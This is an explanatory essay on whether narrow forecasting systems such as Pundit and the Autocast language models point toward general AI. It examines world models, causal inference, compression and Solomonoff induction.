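# Can narrow predictive AI grow into systems with broad world models and common sense?

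## What the question asks

Predictive AI is software that estimates what will happen next from records of what has happened before. Weather services use it to track storms, banks use it to estimate which borrowers will default, and researchers have built programs that use news archives to estimate the probability of events such as epidemics and riots. Forecasting the news seems to require knowing a lot about how people, governments and physical things behave, so some researchers have argued that programs which become good at it are early steps toward general intelligence. Others think that a program can predict well while understanding very little, or that understanding comes from a different kind of training. Part of the disagreement is over words. "Narrow", "world model" and "common sense" each have several meanings, and people often present evidence that fits one meaning as if it supported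 another.

### Narrow and general systems

Narrow predictive AI means a system built or trained to predict one kind of outcome, such as a storm's path, a share price or whether some news event will occur. General intelligence is the ability to do well at very many kinds of task, including ones the system was not prepared for. There is no agreed line between the two, and most definitions are based on the range of tasks a system can do. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes general-purpose AI as systems that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating and generating images. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) more exactly defines a generalist agent as a single system whose expected reward is high when averaged over many environments and tasks, possibly including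 unfamiliar ones. By that measure, a narrow system needs a high expected reward on only one task in one environment.

Anyone who asks whether narrow predictive AI can grow into something general has to specify whether the system is narrow in its task, its training, or both. A program that predicts whether a country's bread prices will rise after a poor harvest by fitting a curve to forty years of prices is narrow in both, since it takes in and produces only prices. A language model (a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further on other goals) can be given the same narrow task, but its training included recipes, economics textbooks, histories of famine and many news reports. If it forecasts well, that is little evidence of where narrow training leads, because it had broad knowledge before it began forecasting. In mixed cases, developers take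 a broadly trained language model and train it further by rewarding forecasts that turn out close to what happened.

### Common sense and background knowledge

The idea of giving a program common sense goes back almost to the start of AI research. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, proposed a program called the advice taker. Users would improve it by giving it facts in a formal language, without needing to know much about how it worked. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

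McCarthy's worked example is a man who sits at his desk at home, has a car at home, and wants to be at the airport. The program starts from about sixteen premises, including that the home is walkable, that the county is drivable, and that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. From these it should derive the instruction to walk to the car. McCarthy required every premise, apart from the goal and the man's present position, to be something that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around would already have in memory. He said it would be cheating to supply the fact that one can drive from this home to this airport, since n places would need n(n−1)/2 such facts and nobody remembers them all.

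Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who took part in the discussion, thought the example skipped the hard part. Even a machine that held millions of facts would have to pick out the few that matter to the problem. In the example, a taxi might be cheaper, and the time of the flight surely matters. McCarthy granted that practical problems would need a far more complex model, but held that the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties. Forecasters face an acute form of Bar-Hillel's problem, because nearly anything might be relevant to next year's bread price but most things aren't.

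Later writers put more weight on the knowledge than on the deduction. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020) gives the example of a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. Readers know that he ate the steak, although the story never mentions eating. In the same article, the AI researcher Michael Witbrock describes common sense as broadly reusable background knowledge that belongs to no particular subject. A usable definition is everyday knowledge of objects, people and events that nearly all adults share and seldom state. This makes it hard to collect, and common-sense databases such as Cyc and ConceptNet are attempts to write it down. Background knowledge is wider and includes what only specialists or locals know. For example, a forecast of bread prices needs the common-sense knowledge that people keep buying bread when its price rises,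 as well as the background knowledge that a certain government subsidises flour.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, separated common-sense knowledge from common-sense reasoning, while admitting that the boundary was not firm. In common-sense reasoning, a new fact can overturn a conclusion without contradicting anything already known. If a colleague has a car, it makes sense to ask for a lift, but not if the car is at the garage, unless the garage will finish in half an hour. This matters a lot for forecasts. A poor harvest suggests that bread prices will rise, learning that the country imports most of its wheat weakens that conclusion, and learning that the exporting countries also had poor harvests restores it.

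In 1984, McCarthy criticised expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. His main example was MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics after doctors entered details of a patient with a blood infection or meningitis. McCarthy reported that, used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But it had no way to represent doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not recognise their own limits. Doctors also could not use MYCIN to find out what would happen if a patient got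 penicillin, because it mapped facts about patients to treatments and contained nothing about what treatments do.

### Three things called a world model

A system that could answer the penicillin question would have what many researchers now call a world model. In the broad sense, this is an internal representation of how some part of the world works that can be used to predict its future states. But usage varies a great deal. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers mean only a learned rule for how one state leads to the next, plus a predictor of reward, while others mean a general-purpose simulator that supports causal inference. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori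 and Russo, 2026) criticizes the term for conflating a predictor, a representation and a causal model.

The standard mathematical picture helps to pull these apart. At time t the world is in a state s(t). An observer never sees s(t) itself, only an observation o(t) that depends on it. Someone takes an action a(t), and the next state depends on the present state and the action. Three different abilities then go by the name of world model:

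- Extrapolation is the ability to give probabilities for the next observation from the earlier ones. It needs only that the patterns in the record continue.
- A correct picture of the hidden state is the ability to work out s(t) from the observations. The hidden state is whatever shapes events without being directly observed, such as a leader's intentions or the amount of grain in private stores.
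- Intervention prediction is the ability to give probabilities for what would follow if someone changed one thing, such as a tax or a dose.

A system can extrapolate well without representing the hidden state. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. They propose that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear one, turns its internal activity into a description of the world's state. To keep the test from being trivial, they add that the same sort of function must not be able to produce that description directly from the raw data. One of their examples is a network that other researchers had trained to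 predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased, a hidden state that the network had not been trained to identify.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition, so a network could pass their test and still be useless for planning. The Shanghai team's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, as well as how observations vary together. A video generator may fail to predict the effects of interventions even if the futures it generates look very realistic.

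### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the distinction between predicting and intervening its usual form. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), he sorts questions into three levels, from lowest to highest. The first, seeing, covers questions such as how likely a shopper who buys toothpaste is to buy floss. Pearl writes this as P(y | x), the probability of y given that we observe x. The second, doing, covers questions such as what will happen if a shop doubles its price. He writes this as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that someone sets x. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

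According to Pearl, sales records alone cannot answer the question about doubling the price, because customers may react to the new price differently from the way they reacted when prices rose in the past. An experiment would help, as would a set of assumptions about what causes what, but more data of the same kind would not. For example, if gender is the only thing that affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, an analyst can compute the drug's effect from ordinary records by taking recovery rates for men and women separately and weighting them by each sex's share of the population. The calculation depends on that assumption about gender, which the records in this example cannot confirm or refute.

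Putting an action into the model's input is not enough either. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes how hidden factors can influence both the choice of action and the outcome, so a model can predict the record accurately and still learn the wrong effect for the action. According to Kori and Russo, for the two kinds of prediction to agree, broadly, either the actions in the data must have been random or the model's state must include every common cause of the action and the outcome. Language models complicate the matter because, as Zhu notes, the text they learn from is full of accounts of what people did and what came of it. Whether training on such text counts as mere seeing is disputed.

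### The bread question, three ways

A trend line needs only past bread prices. It can't use the harvest unless someone adds harvests as a second series, and then it will rely on the past link between harvests and prices. In a country where little has changed in decades, its forecasts may be hard to beat. They will be wrong in the year the government starts to import wheat on a large scale, because neither series records the change.

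A forecaster with background knowledge would start from the base rate, which is how often bread prices rose after earlier poor harvests. They would then adjust it, because flour is only part of the cost of a loaf, imports may fill the gap, and a government facing an election may cap the price. Much of what the forecaster needs to know is hidden state, such as how much grain the merchants really hold and what ministers intend to do. The forecaster uses common sense at every step, mostly without noticing.

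Now suppose the government asks whether it should ban wheat exports. Governments tend to do this when they fear a shortage, so bread prices may well have risen after past bans. A forecaster who hears of a ban is right to raise the probability of a price rise, because the ban suggests a shortage is coming. But the ban itself may lower the price by keeping grain at home. Advising the government requires a causal model that includes both the shortage's effect on the ban and the price, and the ban's effect on supply. Two forecasters could give the same probabilities for every year on record and still disagree completely about what the ban would do.

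### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², averaged over all the questions, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to a rise in bread prices scores 0.04 if prices rise and 0.64 if they don't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score for forecasting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. No forecaster can reduce the second term without better information.

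A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of events given an 80% chance occur. This is easier to achieve than it sounds. Imagine ten years, five with poor harvests, in which bread prices rose six times: four times after a poor harvest and twice after a good one. A forecaster who says 0.6 every year is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. One who says 0.8 after poor harvests and 0.4 after good ones is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.20 because they know that harvests matter. Neither score measures whether a forecaster could foresee the effect of an export ban that no government tried, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast.

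### The views and the disputed points

There are three competing views. The first is that predicting a broad enough range of events forces a system to build a model of the world, so forecasting systems are early steps toward general intelligence. The second is that success at narrow tasks, however impressive, is not a step toward general intelligence. The third is that world models are needed but must come from a different kind of training. Proponents disagree about whether forecasting skill leads to general ability or comes from it, whether accurate predictors learn the process behind their data, whether they can foresee the effects of changes, and whether they have common sense.

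## Early systems that forecast events from news archives and common-sense databases

The computer scientist Kira Radinsky, then a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, built two programs that were accompanied by an early form of the argument that forecasting leads toward general intelligence. She built the first, Pundit, with Sagie Davidovich and Shaul Markovitch. It took a news headline and predicted an event that the reported one might cause. She then worked with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research on a program that estimated whether the events in a news story would lead to deaths, riots or a disease outbreak. Both programs learned from newspaper archives and took background knowledge from databases that people had assembled for other purposes, including the public part of Cyc.

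### Cyc and ConceptNet

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. His staff entered facts and rules by hand in a formal language, and an inference engine deduced further facts from them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives as examples that an apple falls to the ground if you let go of it, that an apple is not bigger than a person, and that Isaac Newton is no longer alive. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and about a million handwritten axioms. According to the discussion forum LessWrong, the project released a free subset called OpenCyc in 2002, which had around 240,000 concepts and 2 million assertions by 2012.

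ConceptNet relied on volunteers instead of specialists. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab invited the public to type everyday facts into a website, then converted the sentences into pairs of phrases joined by a labelled link, such as "knife" and "cutting" joined by "used for". These entries are quicker to collect than Cyc's axioms, but they are less precise and don't support strict deduction.

Pundit drew on OpenCyc, ConceptNet, Wikipedia, the dictionary database WordNet, and Yago, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia. The Linked Data project, whose contributors connect matching entries in different public databases, connected these sources. *Learning Causality for News Events Prediction* (Radinsky, Davidovich and Markovitch, 2012) gives the size of Linked Data as 200 datasets and about 20 billion relations. The graph built from it for Pundit had about a billion labelled links. OpenCyc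 held only about 2 million assertions, so it could have supplied only a very small share of those links.

### How Pundit made a forecast

Pundit's training data came from more than 14 million headlines, nearly all from the New York Times between 1851 and 2009. Headlines are short and regular, and many contain both a cause and its effect. The program searched them for "because", "as", "after", "due to", "because of", "cause" and "lead to". Extra rules excluded non-causal uses of these expressions. For example, Pundit accepted a headline about complaints of fraud after an Afghan vote, but not one about a politician who returned "after 10 years in Lansing".

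In one worked example, Pundit makes a forecast for a flood in Louisiana, starting from old headlines such as "A million flee as huge storm hits Texas coast" (2008) and "Thousands flee as storm whips coast of Florida" (1936). It splits each headline at the word "as" and treats the storm as the cause and people fleeing as the effect.

It then turned each half into a structured event, written as e = ⟨P, O₁, O₂, O₃, O₄, t⟩, where P is the action, O₁ the actor, O₂ the object of the action, O₃ the instrument, O₄ the location and t the time. For the cause in the Texas headline, the action is "hit", the actor is a storm, the object is the coast, the location is Texas and the time is 13 September 2008, with no instrument. This format let the program compare events part by part. If it had only counted shared words, it would have rated a report that the US Army bombed a warehouse in Iraq as more similar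 to a report of Iraq attacking a US base than to one of US Marines attacking a terrorist base in Kabul.

To generalize, Pundit treated two things as similar if the same chain of relations led from both to a third thing. Paris and London count as similar because both are capitals of countries in Europe. The program used the shortest such chain, which kept it from generalizing as broadly as "city on a continent". To compare events, it averaged the distances between their parts. It then grouped cause-and-effect pairs that had similar causes and similar effects, and kept merging the nearest groups until they formed a tree, from specific events at the bottom to general ones at the top. The storm headlines fell into one group because Wikipedia classes storms, hurricanes and floods as weather hazards, and Yago places all the locations in the United States.

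Each group also needed a rule for producing a new effect. For example, if an earthquake in Turkey had led the Red Cross to send help to Ankara, Pundit would search its graph for a link between the cause and the effect and find that Ankara is the capital of Turkey. After an earthquake in Haiti, it would then predict help for Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, instead of Ankara. Each rule came from only about three examples on average.

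Given "Louisiana flood", which was not in its training data, Pundit moved down the tree as long as the next group matched the event more closely than the one above it. It stopped at the group of storms and used that group's rule to forecast that some number of people would flee.

The same method sometimes produced nonsense. People who kill other people are often arrested, so after "lightning kills 5 people" Pundit predicted that the lightning would be arrested. *Learning to Predict from Textual Data* (Radinsky, Davidovich and Markovitch, 2014) described a filter for such cases. For two terms a and b in particular roles, such as lightning as the object and arrest as the action, the filter computed log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] from the New York Times archive. This is positive if the terms appear together more often than they would by chance. The filter also computed scores for broader categories,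 such as natural phenomena, and discarded a forecast if the average score was too low. In a test on 200 forecasts, it removed 90% of those that a human rater had called implausible, and the rater had called 70% of the removed forecasts implausible. It also removed Pundit's forecast, based on an old report of a tornado, that an earthquake in Haiti would turn toward the US Virgin Islands.

### Pundit compared with people

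Pundit's developers tested it on 50 headlines from 2010. For comparison, they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict the most likely result of each event. These people could use any online source and had no time limit, but spent only about four minutes on each headline. Ten other people rated every prediction from 0 (highly implausible) to 4 (highly plausible). Pundit's predictions averaged 3.08 and the human predictions 2.86, a statistically significant difference.

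The researchers also checked whether the predicted events appeared in the news within a year. In the 2012 paper, 58% of Pundit's predictions and 40% of the people's came true in cases where the checkers were highly confident. In cases where the checkers were merely confident, the figures were 49% and 38%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08). In the 2014 paper, the figures were 63% and 42%, and the difference was significant under a different statistical test.

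I̶t is hard to tell how much of this gap reflects foresight.

 

The examples in both papers suggest that people made more specific predictions than Pundit did. When a bomb killed a professor at Tehran University, Pundit predicted a funeral, while a person predicted that students would remember the professor in a memorial service. When a volcano erupted in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Pundit predicted that thousands of people would flee, while a person predicted that scientists in the neighbouring Republic of Congo would investigate the lava beds. Vaguer or more obvious predictions are more likely to come true. Neither Pundit nor the people gave probabilities, so there is no Brier score or measure of calibration.

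Radinsky and colleagues expected experts to forecast better than Pundit, because headlines mostly contain simple causes and effects that the general public already understands. They did not claim that Pundit was better than people. They did show that generalization helped. In 83% of cases, a rater preferred Pundit's forecast to that of a simpler program that looked up the most similar past headline. But only 31% of Pundit's forecasts used a rule that changed the effect from the old example it had matched. The rest repeated that effect.

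Radinsky was more critical in a later interview, published as Gradient Flow's *Forecasting events, from disease outbreaks to sales to cancer research*. She said that causal patterns alone had given "only trivial things", citing the professor's funeral as an example. She explained that a system that learns from stated causes learns only what people already know. She then added correlations.

### Forecasting deaths, disease and riots

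*Mining the Web to Predict Future Events* (Radinsky and Horvitz, 2013) used 22 years of New York Times stories and did not look for causal words. Its program first sorted articles into storylines, or series of reports about one developing story. It grouped articles with similar wording, usually published within 14 days of each other, and favored groups in which the mix of people, places and organizations changed slowly. One storyline ran from a drought in Africa to a storm and then a flood in Rwanda, and finally to a cholera outbreak.

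The program then estimated how likely a target event was to follow a given story. It described the story by a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on, which included the words in the report and facts about the places it mentioned, such as national income, population and the share of land under water. It combined them as

P(target | story) ∝ P(target | f₁) × P(target | f₂) × …

and estimated each factor by counting how often the target had followed stories with that feature. The formula treats the features as independent, which the authors call a naive simplification.

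Many events were too rare to count reliably. Cholera outbreaks in Rwanda, for example, appeared only 33 times in the archive. The program tried replacing Rwanda with "country in Africa" and kept the broader version if it improved precision on the training data. The facts about places greatly changed some estimates. The program estimated a 1% probability that cholera would follow a flood in general, but 14% in countries with more than 5% of their area under water, and 16% if those countries were also densely populated.

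In the main test, the program received the first story in each storyline from 1998 to 2007 and forecast whether the target event would follow. The table lists precision, the share of predicted events that happened, and then recall, the share of events that the program predicted. "Frequency" forecasts are based on how often the event appeared in the archive, and "co-occurrence" forecasts are based on which words tend to appear in the same texts.

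| Target event | Full system | News text only | Frequency | Co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 83% / 81% | 80% / 59% | 59% / under 1% | 46% / 61% |
| Disease outbreaks | 61% / 33% | 44% / 34% | 13% / 3% | 40% / under 1% |
| Riots | 91% / 51% | 88% / 38% | 50% / 1% | 61% / 14% |

The full system clearly beat both baselines. Its disease warnings came a median of 12 days before the reports of an outbreak, but it missed two thirds of the outbreaks. When it forecast news headlines of every kind, its recall was 100% but its precision was only 24%, so about three in four of its predictions were wrong. No people took part in the comparison. The co-occurrence method stood in for human judgment, although it was a program for estimating whether readers would agree that one text implies another.

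The best-known finding came from storylines in Angola and Bangladesh, which suggested that a drought raised the risk of cholera after later storms. Radinsky and Horvitz thought that human experts might overlook a link over such a long period. They reported that cholera appeared later in the storyline after 84% of droughts in Bangladesh. In the Gradient Flow interview, Radinsky instead described 84% as the share of cholera outbreaks that came after a drought, a different quantity. Neither figure shows whether drought raised the risk unless we also know how often cholera broke out when there had been no drought. Cholera was common in Bangladesh anyway. A study that the paper cites estimated about 50,000 cases even in the milder years of the late 1980s. Radinsky also said that the Angolan pattern rested on about six examples.

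### What the databases added and where they failed

The table shows that most of the second program's precision on deaths and riots came from the news text. Outside knowledge mainly increased recall for those events and precision for disease. The useful facts were mostly about categories and geography, for example that Rwanda is in Africa or that Ankara is the capital of Turkey. An encyclopedia would contain these facts, so they are not the unstated everyday knowledge that Lenat set out to collect.

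Pundit forecast that lightning would be arrested because it lacked everyday knowledge. Radinsky and colleagues wrote that the right solution would be a store of facts about who or what can perform each action, and on what, but that such knowledge was "currently not available", even though Pundit's sources included OpenCyc and ConceptNet. They instead filtered forecasts by counting words in newspapers. This works as long as newspapers report ordinary events often enough, and it may also remove forecasts of possible events that have never happened.

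Pundit also depended on finding the right entries and links in its graph. It had to recognize that "U.S." meant the United States and not the University of Salford, and it matched the right entry 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the part of the event. From bombings in New York, it learned a rule that the mayor would condemn the attack. It applied the rule by finding the city that a borough belonged to and then that city's mayor. The rule produced nothing for a bombing in Baghdad, because the graph had no borough link for Baghdad. A person would have seen at once that some official would probably condemn the attack. This is the brittleness that McCarthy had criticized in expert systems, although Pundit covered far more subjects than MYCIN did.

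### The argument from prediction to intelligence

In *Learning causality from textual data*, the abstract of a Microsoft Research talk, Radinsky argued that understanding causality and predicting events are fundamental to intelligent behavior, since planning, making decisions, answering questions and working out what a user wants all depend on them. People have recorded much of their causal knowledge in text, and the web gives programs access to news archives and encyclopedias. She concluded that this knowledge could be the basis for "true human-like prediction" by a system that learns, understands language and has intuitions and general world knowledge.

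In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik writes that he once dismissed machine learning as "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind after studying cognitive science, because the brain's individual algorithms can look just as unintelligent. He came to think it plausible that broad AI could emerge from a lot of work on narrow AI if people put the parts together in the right ways. Pundit combined parts on a small scale, using a grammar parser, a verb dictionary, several databases and a clustering method, but they all served one task.

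The experiments support much less than either claim. They show that Pundit could name a plausible consequence of a news event about as well as paid non-experts, and that the later program could find useful warning signs for a few kinds of event. Radinsky and colleagues called the result evidence that a machine could achieve "one of the most desirable goals of general AI", but they did not test whether Pundit could plan, make decisions or answer questions. Radinsky may be right that those abilities require prediction, but a program that predicts may still lack them.

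The connections these programs learned were also not necessarily causal. Pundit learned which events headline writers connect with words like "because" and "after". Those words reflect what people believe about causes, and "after" often means only that one event came later. The 2013 program could in principle find connections that nobody had written down, but Radinsky acknowledged in the interview that she did not know which of those correlations were causal.

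Wikipedia's editors, linguists and Lenat's staff had supplied the general knowledge before the forecasting began, and learning to forecast did not make the databases any richer in common sense. According to Gradient Flow, Radinsky applied the same algorithms to predicting cancer from patients' blood samples. But this required new medical data, so she was reusing the method, not any knowledge of the world that the program had gained from the news.

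### Autocast and the move to language models

Within a decade, researchers could get broad background knowledge from a pretrained language model instead of a set of databases. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested such models on judgmental forecasting, which covers events with too little past data for a purely statistical method. Its dataset, Autocast, has 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments, on subjects such as elections, the economy and technology. It also includes more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model's search can be limited to articles published before a question closed. The models trained on earlier questions and were tested on questions whose answers became known between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

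The most accurate model on true-or-false questions combined T5, a language model from Google, with a search step that supplied ten relevant articles. It got 65% right, compared with 92% for the combined forecast of the human participants and 50% for guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the best model scored 37%, compared with 81% for people and 22% for guessing. The models were also badly calibrated. The human scores are a demanding standard because they come from the last combined forecast before each question closed, when the answer may already have been fairly clear. Still, T5 performed almost as well as people on a standard reading test, so being able to answer questions about a text was not enough for good forecasting.

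Pundit's 63% is not comparable to this 65%. Pundit generated its own prediction for each headline, and that prediction could be obvious, while the Autocast models had to answer questions that tournament organizers had chosen because the public cared about the answers.

T5 answered true-or-false questions more accurately when it was given news articles. Without them, it scored 60% or 61%, and larger versions did no better than the smallest. With them, accuracy rose from 62% to 65% as the models grew from 0.2 billion to 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models were better at extracting relevant information from the articles. Bar-Hillel had raised this problem of relevance in 1959.

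These models had no event templates, hand-built categories or rules about capitals and mayors. They gained their general knowledge from text, as Radinsky had proposed, but did so by learning to fill in missing words. They were then trained on forecasting questions. The forecasting systems of 2024 to 2026 also start from pretrained language models, though far larger ones.

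## The view that broad prediction produces a model of the world

Language models gain most of their general knowledge by learning to predict text. Some researchers think that learning to predict any sufficiently varied data would have a similar effect. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave a well-known argument for this in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and a system needs to have followed the clues to predict the name well. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world". He argued that a network can only predict text very well by learning some representation of the people and situations that produced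 it, and that better prediction requires a more detailed representation.

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. A system that predicts varied data well has, in effect, compressed it.
2. The shortest description of the data describes the process that generated it.
3. Training finds such descriptions, at least roughly.
4. A system that has such a description can use it for other tasks.

### Prediction and compression

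Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver what happened in as few binary digits as possible, and both have a copy of the same forecaster. They can agree on short codes for outcomes that the forecaster thought likely and long codes for surprises. The ideal code for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. An outcome that the forecaster gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, one given 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits, and one given only 0.1 costs about 3.3 bits. Over a sequence, the costs add up. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length of a compressed text as

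Σ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text xᵢ after reading all the earlier ones.

Arithmetic coding gets very close to this length. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that came next, then divides that part the same way. Likely symbols shrink the interval only a little, so a predictable text ends in a fairly wide interval, which takes few digits to identify. A receiver with the same model can reverse the steps and recover the text exactly.

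The ten years of bread prices from the section on scoring forecasts work the same way. Recording which years prices rose takes about 9.7 bits with a forecaster who says 0.6 every year. It takes about 8.5 bits, or 1.2 fewer, with one who knows that harvests matter and says 0.8 after poor harvests and 0.4 after good ones, provided that the receiver also knows the harvests.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) pointed out that developers already train language models to minimize this same sum, and so train them to compress. The team then used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress other kinds of data. In their results table, Chinchilla reduced patches of photographs to 48% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced speech recordings to 21%, compared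 with 30.3% for FLAC, a format designed for audio. (The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla.)

The researchers also trained small networks only on Wikipedia. The largest one reported, with 3.2 million parameters, compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but made photographs and speech recordings more than twice as large. A network one sixteenth of the size did worse on Wikipedia but better on photographs and speech. This suggests that making a narrow predictor larger may only make it better at its narrow task. The comparison with Chinchilla doesn't isolate the effect of broad training, though, because Chinchilla is also about 20,000 times larger.

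One objection is that the size of the compressed file should include the forecaster. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and each test file was 1 gigabyte, so if the sender has to transmit the model too, the "compressed" file is about 140 times as large as the original. The usual reply is that the model's size is fixed, so it matters less as the data grows. The rule about harvests takes more bits to write down than the roughly 1.2 it saves on ten years of prices in one country, so it isn't worth including there. If the same pattern held in a thousand countries, the rule would save more than 1,200 bits. Delétang and colleagues also describe a method in which the receiver trains an identical model on the data as it arrives, so the sender transmits only the short training program and not the parameters.

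### From a short description to the process behind the data

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A very short program can print the 9s, but a program for the random number has to contain nearly all of its digits. If data has a short program, the program expresses some structure in the data. Proponents of the broad-prediction view think that for data about the world, this structure will be whatever in the world produced the data.

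The mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what an ideal predictor based on this idea would be. It combines every predictor q that someone could write as a computer program and gives more weight to shorter programs:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x)

Here ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits and q(x) is the probability it gives to the data x. Suppose that one of these programs is the true source of the data. The sum includes that program's term, so S(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x). Taking logarithms gives

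−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the number of bits that Solomonoff's predictor needs to encode the data, and −log₂ q(x) is the number needed by a forecaster who already knew the true source. If the program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the predictor never needs more than 1,000 bits beyond what that forecaster needs, however long the sequence. Its errors must therefore shrink toward zero. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, give the usual form of the result for binary data. The expected squared gap between the predictor's probability and the true one, summed over all time steps, is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ.

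No real system can meet the conditions, because no computer can calculate S(x) exactly. Doing so would require knowing what every possible program eventually does, including those that run forever. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) notes that a computer can approximate S(x) as closely as one likes given enough time, and that Solomonoff did not think the problem prevented practical use. But there is no general way to tell how close the approximation is at any point. The theorem also assumes that a computable process generates the data. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that the theorem does not prove this about the physical world.

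Program length also depends on the programming language. For any string, someone could design a language in which its program is 1 bit long. Rathmanner and Hutter exclude such languages by assuming a "natural" one, but admit that "natural" has no rigorous definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. That long-run success is less reassuring for a forecaster with forty years of prices, because a bad choice could add more bits to the bound than the data contains.

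A deeper objection is that a predictor can have the correct probabilities the theorem guarantees and still be wrong about the mechanism. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) notes that different mechanisms can fit the same observations, as with the two bread forecasters who disagreed only about the export ban.

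Proponents can reply that this is why the data must be varied. A false account of bread prices might fit the prices, but it would probably make poor predictions about shipping, farmers' debts or what ministers say to each other in private. The more varied the data, the fewer false accounts will fit it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some mechanisms may differ only in what would happen after a change nobody has made.

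### Whether training finds short descriptions

Even if the shortest description of the world's text is a model of the world, training might not find anything like it. Wan and Mei argue that training does find it approximately. For any text, they construct a program made of the language model, the compressed text and instructions for decompressing it. Lower training loss makes the compressed text shorter, so they interpret training as a search for short programs. They conclude that next-word prediction approximates Solomonoff's method.

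Wan and Mei's proof has a weak step. They treat the model's parameters as part of the programming language, because the parameters no longer change after training, and so don't count them toward the program's length. But this language then contains everything the model learned from its training data. This is clearly the kind of built-in bias that Rathmanner and Hutter meant to exclude by assuming a natural language. Because the proof leaves out the parameters, it shows only that a good model compresses text, which was already known, and not that the model itself is a short description.

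Zenil and colleagues tested the claim on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of digits generated by small programs and recorded the probabilities the models assigned to the next digit. They compared these forecasts with those of a simple method that only counts how often each digit has appeared. By the inequality above, a Solomonoff-style mixture that gave this counting method a weight of 0.1 could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. The models also assigned some probability to digits that none of the programs could have produced next.

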